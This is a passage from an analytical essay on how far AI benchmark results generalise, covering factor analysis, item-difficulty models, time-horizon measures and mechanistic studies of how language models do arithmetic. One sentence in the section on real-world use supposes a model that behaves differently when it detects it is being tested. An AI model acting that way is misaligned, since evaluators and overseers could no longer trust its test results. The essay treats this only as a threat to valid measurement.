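Scores were steadier for larger models. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, five rewordings per question shifted scores on a film-recommendation task by roughly 0 to 8 points, and scores on graduate-level science questions by somewhat more. Jo and Wilson treat these results as preliminary, but the results suggest that sensitivity to wording differs between models, so an evaluator can't apply a margin measured on one model to another.

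### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also handle a concept well in one kind of task and badly in another. In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it. They tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model might explain a rhyme scheme correctly, then fill a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme.

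They argue that a teacher can test a whole topic with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways, which good questions reveal. If a model misunderstands the topic in ways that no person does, it may pass all the questions and still go wrong almost anywhere else. In that case, passing a benchmark borrowed from a human exam would not justify concluding that the model understands the whole topic, even though the same result would justify that conclusion about a person.

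This is a good explanation of how a licence can fail to transfer, but the experiment's design supports a weaker claim than the name suggests. Defining a sonnet and writing one are different tasks, and many people can do only the first. To show that models fail in ways people don't, researchers need to give people the same pairs of tasks and compare how often each group defines a concept correctly but makes a mistake when using it. An occasional mistake isn't enough evidence either, since people who can add sometimes forget to carry a digit.

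A nominalist can accept the result by keeping separate records of how well a model defines a concept and how well it applies it. The result is a bigger problem for an essentialist who inferred from good definitions that the model has the concept, because whatever produces the definitions evidently doesn't guarantee that the model applies the concept correctly.

### From the benchmark to people's requests

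Real use is the furthest that a benchmark score has to generalise, and how well it holds there depends first on how the benchmark's makers chose the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks (about 31) used items selected purely at random from a defined set of tasks, and roughly another 10% combined random selection with other methods.

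Many of the rest used whatever was easy to obtain. The share that relied at least partly on convenient data is either 27% or 39%, because the review describes its figure in two ways. Bean and colleagues give an example that bears directly on the claim about longer numbers. AIME, a school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it does on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

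Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a made-up conversation believe. Only 16% reported any measure of uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. But a few points either way wouldn't change the conclusion that random selection is rare.

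Benchmark makers seldom check whether scores hold in actual use. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which was not necessarily actual use. To find out whether scores predict results in use, researchers would have to test several systems on the same benchmark and then on the same job. Magesh and colleagues measured how often legal research products made false statements, but they didn't check whether systems with higher benchmark scores made fewer of them.

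Realistic test items only partly justify generalising from a benchmark score to real use. SWE-bench takes its problems from real software projects, but it scores a fix only by whether the tests pass. Maintainers also care whether they can understand the new code and whether it causes problems later. A system could therefore keep the same pass rate in real use and still write code that maintainers are unhappy with.

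All these comparisons assume that a model responds to a test input as it would to the same input from a user. A model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested breaks that assumption, and adding more test items won't fix this if it detects those as tests too.

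## Whether common factors predict untested tasks, and what that would prove

New, reworded and private test items all belong to already tested tasks. A claim about other tasks extends the results to untested ones, for example from sums to percentages, or from school mathematics to contract law. Anyone who makes such a claim has to explain what connects the tasks, and the usual explanation is that many tasks draw on the same few abilities. If evaluators can measure those abilities, a model's results on twenty tasks might predict its result on a twenty-first.

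Psychologists have looked for such abilities in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called *g*. Researchers now study language models with the statistical methods that grew out of his work.

### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose a thousand models take tests of addition, law and chemistry, and those that do well on one test tend to do well on the other two. The analyst treats each score as the sum of two parts. One part comes from a hidden quantity, the factor, which affects all three tests, and the rest is peculiar to that test. Once every test has the same average and spread,

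score = loading × factor + remainder.

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the factor. If addition has a loading of 0.8, the factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in addition scores. If law has a loading of 0.7, the correlation between the two tests should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because they share only the factor. In practice, the analyst starts with the correlations, finds the loadings that best reproduce them, and adds more factors if one isn't enough.

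A related method, principal component analysis, treats all the variation in scores as shared, so it does not separate out variation specific to one test, such as the effect of an awkward answer format.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response models apply a similar idea to single items. In the simplest, the Rasch model, each AI model has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right answer is

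P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

This is the logistic function, which has an S-shaped graph. A model with an ability of 2 gets an item of difficulty 0 right about 88% of the time, one of difficulty 2 half the time, and one of difficulty 4 about 12% of the time. If the items offer five options and the model can guess, the 12% rises to about 30%.

The predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 2 has no meaning apart from the items.

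An evaluator who wants to predict success on an untested item therefore needs to know its difficulty beforehand. If they know only that it lies between 0 and 4, this model's predicted chance of success could be anything from 88% down to 12%. Testing the model on more items would measure its ability more precisely but wouldn't narrow that range. Evaluators usually estimate an item's difficulty from other models' results on it. If no model has been tested on the item, they may be able to estimate its difficulty from its features, such as the number of digits in a sum.

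### How many factors do language models have?

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a single general factor in 2024. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used principal components to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers, then used those numbers to predict performance on other tasks.

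Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, repeated both kinds of analysis on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The analyses used the models' scores on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and another for 16%. These percentages exclude variance specific to individual tasks. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the whole leaderboard covered only 64 architectures.

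Larger models tended to score higher on the dominant factor, and size accounted for about 47% of the variance in it. Kearns's conclusion that the factor is an illusory proxy for size, not a general ability, seems too strong. Size doesn't explain more than half of the variance, and the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

The dominant factor split up in another version of the analysis, but not because of size. Kearns converted the scores to a scale based on the odds of success, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. On that scale, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance before Kearns included size in the analysis. Including it only changed the 37% to 36%. Whether these models have one dominant factor or three therefore depends on the scale the analyst uses for the scores,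 which is a problem for counting real abilities this way.

Kearns also tested whether factors predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the factors from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those factors related to the missing task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's preferred model, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. Both factor methods beat size on all 19 tasks, so the factors contain some information that size doesn't. The difference between the two methods could easily be chance, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it.

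This is useful evidence, but thousands of weaker models had already attempted each "missing" task. The experiment shows that factors help predict how a stronger model will do on a task weaker models have tried. It doesn't test whether factors help predict results on a task no model has tried.

The same limit applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by fitting an item response model to scores on many benchmarks. The index can be used to compare models that have no useful benchmark in common, by linking them through other models and benchmarks that overlap with both. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. Someone who knows a model's index can predict its score on a benchmark that other models have taken, but a new benchmark has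 no estimated difficulty to put into the formula.

### Rating the difficulty first

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) gets difficulty from the items themselves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

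The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives each scale a written rubric with examples at every level. In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

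The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items that make no higher demand on any other scale. One, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where typical items demand only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where typical demands are around 4 or 5. The ratings explain why the scores are so far apart even though both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning.

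For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict success on individual items from each item's 19 numbers alone. They compared this predictor with a small LLaMA language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a random forest that used standard numerical summaries of the words. They tested all three on new items from tasks in the training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it.

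Accuracy was the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the stronger ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
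| Question text, read by a trained LLaMA model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A prediction from a model's average score alone gets 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance.

The ratings did no better than the LLaMA predictor on familiar tasks, but they did better on new benchmarks, where the word summaries did slightly worse than chance. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the LLaMA predictor.

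This is good evidence that evaluators can predict performance on untested tasks, at least for text questions with checkable answers. The predictions were worse for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For o1, the predictions' accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and missing combinations of demands in their data. They expect better coverage to close the gap, but they haven't yet shown that it does. Today's models are much stronger than the 15 tested, so the shortage of hard items matters more now.

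It is less clear that the method succeeds because models have 18 abilities. The random forest doesn't use the ability estimates. It learns from thousands of a model's results which combinations of ratings are associated with failure. Three of its inputs (unusualness, length and guessability) aren't ratings of general ability or knowledge. The preprint reports that six of the dimensions give comparably high accuracy, whereas the published paper claims that no subset or rival scheme comes close to the full set. In an essay urging other researchers to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of categories is "not that relevant" provided that researchers then build predictive models from it. If several ways of dividing up ability predict about equally well, successful prediction can't show which division is real.

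### Where the items run out

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates task difficulty on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes to complete the task. It fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

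An invented example shows why the measurements fail there. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take four hours, and a model completes 80% of them, so its odds of success are 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time the length doubles, they reach 1 to 1 at 16 hours, which is the model's horizon. If they fall by a factor of four with each doubling, the horizon is eight hours, and if they fall by about 30%, it is 64 hours. The evaluator can estimate the slope from shorter tasks, but if the model completes nearly all of those, there are few failures to estimate it from. The choice of curve can then matter as much as the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

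The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but METR would have to add them quickly. Anthropic estimates that horizons double roughly every four months. On that trend, a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would reach 64 hours by November, so METR would need tasks that take a skilled person more than a week of full-time work.

ADeLe has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Its scales have few items at level 5 and none above it, yet the published abilities of some models exceed 5. Zhou and colleagues fit each curve with an assumed point of nearly zero success at level 20, which carries half the weight in the fit. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on where they put that point.

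Length is also an ambiguous measure of difficulty. A model that gets each one-minute step right 99% of the time will complete 69 steps in a row about half the time, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Its horizon would be 69 minutes even if every step were trivial. Another model might reach the same horizon by solving hour-long problems that don't break down into easy steps. Zhou and colleagues rate length separately because putting ten simple additions into one item makes failure more likely without requiring more mathematics.

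### A general factor without a general ability

Even if a few factors predict performance across many tasks, they may not cause it. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations Spearman attributed to a general ability can arise without one.

Suppose success depends on 1,000 small elements, such as individual facts and tricks. Each element has the same chance of being present in a model, independently of the other elements. A model's score on a test is the number of relevant elements it has. Addition draws on 600 elements chosen at random, and law on 500.

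On average, 60% of the law elements are also addition elements, so the tests share 300. Each element contributes the same amount of variance, which we can call 1. The variances of the two scores are then 600 and 500, and their covariance, which comes only from the shared elements, is 300. The correlation is

300 / √(600 × 500) ≈ 0.55.

If two tests draw on fractions *p* and *q* of the elements, their expected correlation is √(*pq*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.5).

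A factor analysis of these scores would find a general factor. The loadings would be √0.6 (0.77) for addition and √0.5 (0.71) for law, and their product, 0.55, matches the correlation between the two tests, as Spearman's theory requires. A chemistry test that draws on 40% of the elements would fit the same pattern, with a loading of √0.4 (0.63). The factor behaves like the total number of elements a model has, so it isn't entirely fictional. But that total is a summary, like a batting average, and doesn't cause any of the right answers.

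For many predictions, the difference doesn't matter. If a new test also draws on a random half of the elements, the total predicts it as well as it predicts law. Someone who defines an ability by its expected correlations, as Freiesleben does, may not need anything more. But a new task may depend on particular elements. If long sums require one procedure for carrying digits across many places, a model with 900 of the 1,000 elements can still fail at them because it lacks that one.

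Training could help distinguish the two theories. If extra practice at addition improves a general ability, law scores should rise too. On Thomson's theory, they should rise only if the practice supplies elements that law also uses. Kearns's data can't distinguish them because they record only how existing models differ, and Kearns accepts that they don't support causal conclusions.

### Differences between models and causes within one

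Language models also differ from Thomson's imaginary ones in that their elements are unlikely to be independent. A developer who trains a larger model on more data tends to give it more elements of every kind, which would make scores on different tasks rise together even if the tasks had no elements in common.

Three models, small, medium and large, might score 40%, 60% and 80% on addition and 30%, 50% and 70% on law. The two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, so one factor would account for all the differences between the models. But each model might still use separate procedures for the two subjects. In that case, disabling the large model's procedure for addition would leave its law score at 70%, and the factor would describe only how the three models differ.

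A pattern across individuals can even reverse within an individual. Practised typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated across typists. But a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes.

Conversely, an ability that every model needs may not show up as a factor. If all the models in a study read English equally well, reading English doesn't explain any differences between their scores, so factor analysis won't detect it, even though every right answer depends on it. The ADeLe Team uses this point to explain why studies disagree about the number of factors. Newer models all share some abilities that varied among earlier models, and each study also uses different tests. The team is promoting its own method, but it is clearly right about this point, since an ability that doesn't vary between models can't correlate with anything.

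It also cites a 2025 analysis of benchmark scores by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found two components and titled his piece "Benchmark scores = general capability + Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. Claudiness is a reasonable name for a difference between one company's models and everyone else's. Hardly anyone would suppose that it is a faculty a model uses to answer questions, but the same mathematics produces the factors called "reasoning".

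The team goes too far, though, when it says that having only one to three underlying capabilities is inconsistent with the uneven performance observed in language models. A factor can account for most of the variance that tasks share while a large part of each task's variance remains specific to that task, and a model's performance can be uneven in those task-specific parts.

### Difficulty without a theory

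Voudouris and colleagues object to item response models that estimate difficulty only from the results. They argue that such a model rates an item as difficult because systems fail it, and rates a system as high in ability because it passes items that others fail. Neither estimate explains what makes the item hard. Two items with the same difficulty may require quite different skills, and the model gives no guidance on how to write a new item of difficulty 3. This matters especially to them because they hold that a capability relates success to measurable features of the task.

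They also complain that the estimates depend on which systems the analyst includes. Adding stronger models can alter an unchanged older model's measured ability. This seems to happen with Epoch's index, which gives o1 a score of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one.

A defender can reply that the circularity is less serious than it sounds. An analyst can estimate item difficulties from fifty models, test a fifty-first on a few items, and predict its results on the rest. Those predictions could be wrong, so the difficulties are more than a record of which systems failed which items. But the method can't cover items that no system has tried.

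The dependence on other models is also limited if the item response model is correct, because adding systems should then change the estimates only through sampling error and the arbitrary choice of zero point and units. Analysts can fix the scale by holding a few items' difficulties constant. The 0.4-point change for o1 is small compared with the gap of about 25 points between o1 and GPT-6 Astra.

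This defence fails if different tasks are hard for new kinds of model, and the ADeLe results suggest that they are. Models trained to reason step by step had much higher quantitative and logical reasoning abilities, while knowledge depended mostly on model size. A long logic puzzle might then be harder than a question about an obscure enzyme for a large model of the older kind, but easier for a small reasoning model. No single pair of difficulties can be right for both models, whatever zero point the analyst chooses. A single score per model can still track overall progress, but it may be a poor guide to which of two models will solve a particular puzzle.

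Voudouris and colleagues accept some uses of item response models. They approve of studies of human memory in which psychologists use a theory to predict which lists will be hard to recall, then use the model to refine the measurement. They also acknowledge that one extension, the linear logistic test model, can generalise to new items because it calculates an item's difficulty from its features. ADeLe follows the same principle, but it isn't independent support for their position because José Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both papers.

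The addition model's odds of success halved with each extra digit, so each digit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to an item's difficulty. Suppose that each carry adds another 0.3. A typical five-digit sum, which this model gets right with odds of 4 to 1, might have two carries. An eight-digit sum with four carries has three more digits and two more carries, which add 3 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.3, or about 2.7, to its difficulty. That divides the odds by about 15 and gives a success rate of about 22%. No model has to attempt the sum first, but like the curve of success against length, the formula is reliable only if the pattern continues past five digits.

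## Whether knowledge of the mechanism extends the licence

A formula fitted to short sums predicts success on long ones only if the model handles both in the same way. If an evaluator can't tell from the scores whether it does, they could look inside the model. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record or alter any step of its computation, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to work out what procedure a trained network carries out.

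If a model adds the way the calculator's circuit does, its procedure also applies to untested numbers, up to whatever limit it has. If the model instead combines many narrow rules, such as one for answers between 150 and 180, its success on short sums is no reason to expect it to succeed where those rules don't apply. Only the first kind of model has the single cause that essentialists need.

### Adding by rotation

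The clearest findings come from small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small network did such sums by treating numbers as angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network can combine angles in this way with identities such as

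cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Some networks trained to add numbers use a procedure that researchers call the Clock algorithm. Another group found that some networks trained on the same task use a different procedure, which they named Pizza. So an evaluator who knows how one model adds can't assume that the next one adds the same way.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

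The models represented each number partly as a position on a line and partly as angles on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, 37 and 47 have the same angle on the circle that repeats every 10, because both end in 7. A line and a circle together make a helix. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, builds a helix for their sum, and converts that into an answer.

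They tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity during one run with activity from another. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced its representation of the first number with a helix for a different number, and measured how far the output moved towards the new sum. At the layer where the helix worked best, it had 86% of the effect of swapping in the model's complete internal state for that number.

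Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts when all the others stayed at their average values. Calculating those neurons' inputs from the helix, instead of using the real ones, preserved about three quarters of the performance. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses something like a helix. But they could not isolate the central step of the algorithm, which turns two helices into one for the sum. They suspect, but have not shown, that the model uses trigonometric identities for this step.

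### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers first used patching to find the model's arithmetic circuit, the components that matter for sums. To check it, they fixed every other component at its average and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. On a scale where 0% means every component is at its average and 100% is the intact model, the circuit scored 96%. In the later layers, it needed only about 200 neurons per layer.

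Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One responded to 226 − 68 because the answer was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every answer in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the probability of answers ending in 8, and a third does the same for answers between 120 and 160. Then 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind and called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

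Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on sums the rule applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and cut it less on other sums. The rules therefore affect the answers, but they overlap enough that the model can often answer correctly without one of them.

Even a good list of a model's rules may be a poor guide to which sums it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested a version of the idea that a model fails where no rule applies. They found that, on average, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but for the wrong sums the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

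### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 follows a pattern that repeats every 10, so Nikankin and colleagues can count it as a rule about last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark can count it as part of a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are important but think they are only part of the mechanism. The teams mainly disagree about whether the parts form an orderly procedure for building the answer, which depends on the step nobody has isolated.

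The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which account is right. The 96% shows that the researchers found the right components, but not that they understood how those components work. The 91% shows how many neurons they could label. Both teams also ran their patching experiments only on sums the model got right, although GPT-J got about a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong.

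Which team is right hardly matters for the claim about longer numbers, because both used only numbers that fit in one token. Tokens are the chunks of text that language models process. The Llama models represent any number up to 999 as a single token but split longer ones into several. To add 41,203,877 to another long number, a model has to combine these tokens and carry between them, and neither study examined how it does that.

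The helix may not extend unchanged to three-digit numbers. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and the helix's circles have the same angles for 37 and 137, so only its linear part distinguishes them. Finding a Clock in a language model is therefore much less informative about how it adds long numbers than finding the adding circuit in a calculator.

### Word problems and ten-digit numbers

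Later work has extended these findings to other kinds of input, but *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama models use the same neurons for sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code. This is directly relevant to problems about crates. They found a small set of neurons that was important in all three formats. Switching these neurons off badly damaged the models' arithmetic, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

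The models still did much better in some formats than in others. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplication problems right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures. They conclude that the formats share a mechanism and that the failures come from differences in its activity.

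The experiment is less conclusive than its 97% result makes it seem. The copied neurons are in the later layers, where the model is already working out its answer, so copying their activity may just have transferred a finished answer. The neurons' roles also varied across the three formats. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons followed the same types of rule in all three, and for the other operations the figure was 20% to 25%.

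Even if the mechanism is the same, the model can fail before using it. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, in which the components that gather the numbers for a sum written in symbols did not work for word problems or code. An evaluator who finds the right adding neurons still needs to know whether the numbers reach them.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied much longer numbers. They gave Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate the carry from digits it hasn't yet written.

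In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The columns to its right add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model forms a noisy estimate of the 1.51 and rounds it down. If so, the model should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number.

The errors fit this pattern well, and the best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, a value of 1.51 almost never produces the wrong carry, but 1.95 does so about 16% of the time and 1.99 about 42%. The predicted curve accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. In a separate test, the researchers recalculated digits from the model's internal estimates and got 86.7% right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only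 to 90.5%, so the carry estimate seems to be the larger source of error.

Knowing this mechanism is more useful to an evaluator than a list of neurons because the evaluator can use it to identify particular untested sums that are likely to go wrong. But Wen and colleagues say that the amount of noise depends on how complex the task is. To predict results on 20-digit numbers, the evaluator would also have to know how noisy the estimate is at that length, which can't be determined from the mechanism alone.

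### A guarantee for inputs nobody ran

Knowledge of a mechanism can sometimes support a proof. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check every one, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

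The networks give each number in the input an attention weight, which controls how much that number affects the output. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the networks copy the number with the largest weight. If the input is 12, 40, 7 and 35, the 40 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 35, so the network outputs 40.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all possible inputs. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Claims in the explanation, such as that the order of the four numbers hardly matters, suggest shortcuts for the program. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the worst case. A mistaken explanation can therefore make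 the bound too low to be useful, but it can't make the bound false.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's basic structure and ignore the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs need far less computation, but their guarantees are weaker. A bound of 95.3% means the network could still fail on almost 800,000 inputs, though the true average is about 13,000 failures. Some short proofs that handled the unexplained parts more crudely guaranteed less than 0.001% accuracy.

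Someone who wanted only the average could estimate it more closely by sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 random inputs are enough to come within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But no sample can rule out very rare failures. A proof with a bound of 100% would rule them out, although none of the shorter proofs comes close to that.

These proofs also change how we can answer Hume on induction. A compact proof covers millions of inputs without testing the model on each one. Once the weights are fixed, we can no longer conceive of the network breaking the proven bound, because mathematics rules it out. The remaining matter of fact is whether the computer runs those weights as specified.

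### Why the proofs have stayed small

The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. Suppose that 1,000 components each add an unexplained error of up to one unit, in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and usually total no more than a few dozen units. But a proof can't rely on that cancellation, so its bound has to cover a total of 1,000. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next, leaving a bound that guarantees nothing.

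*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful one should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The method is useful for this even when the bound is too low to reassure a customer. Researchers have since extended the proofs to networks that do modular addition and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that larger models remain difficult mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand. It explores a tool that splits a network's activity into simpler features, but does not yet turn the result into a formal proof.

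Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a weaker guarantee in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from a mechanism observed on one input and prove that some of its properties persist under small changes to that input. For example, they can certify that the same parts of the input keep receiving the most attention. The guarantee covers the mechanism but not the answer, and it wouldn't extend from five-digit numbers to six-digit ones unless the certified range included both.

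Proofs also need an exact definition of success and of the inputs they cover. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but the set of all clear English word problems about addition would be much harder to define, and nobody has a formal definition of a good legal memo.

### The extrapolator's circle

Without a proof, a mechanism found on tested inputs supports a claim about untested inputs only if it also operates on them. Suppose toxicologists want to infer from experiments on rats that a chemical causes cancer in people. They need to know that it works by the same mechanism in both, but if they already knew enough about people to establish that, they wouldn't need the rat experiments. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in a 2008 book on extrapolation in biology and social science.

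Suppose an evaluator has found the mechanism a model uses for short sums and wants to know whether it also handles six-digit numbers. They could run the model on six-digit sums and record its internal activity, but they could then check the model's answers directly, so the mechanism would seem to add nothing. The arithmetic studies that analysed only correct answers have a further limitation, because their findings apply to a new sum only if the model processes that sum in the same way as the ones it gets right.

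Steel replies that partial knowledge is often enough. Researchers need to compare only the stages where the mechanisms are likely to differ in ways that affect the outcome. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice, largely because mice neutralise it better. Toxicologists can study how human bodies process the poison without waiting for cancers to develop.

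Evaluators also know some points where how a model adds might change. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes at 100, Llama models start splitting numbers into multiple tokens at 1,000, and word problems may need different components to gather the numbers. Examining the model's internals on a few sums on either side of these boundaries should be more informative than testing thousands of sums between them. If the same components perform the same functions on both sides, the evaluator has some reason to expect the model to keep using the same procedure.

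This works only if the list of likely differences is reasonably complete. Toxicologists can base their list on decades of research comparing species, but nobody has a similar record for language models. If the model's procedure fails at seven digits for a reason that isn't on the list, we face Goodman's riddle again.

Proofs from the weights avoid the circle. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation by studying one network, but the finished proof doesn't assume that what they saw there holds anywhere else. It derives a bound for all inputs from the weights, which are the same for every input. I think such a proof fully answers Steel's problem, but so far these proofs exist only for very small networks with simple tasks.

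### Do evaluators need the mechanism?

An evaluator can map success against length and carrying, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend, without knowing the mechanism. This is an important advantage for capabilities such as reasoning, where Freiesleben finds the mechanistic evidence unconvincing.

The work on ten-digit numbers partly supports this approach. The carry value is a property of the problem, so anyone can calculate it and plot a model's errors against it without access to the weights. Wen and colleagues had a reason to choose that property over dozens of others because they had studied the mechanism. An evaluator who plotted errors only against the number of digits would have missed the difference between problems with carry values of 1.51 and 1.99.

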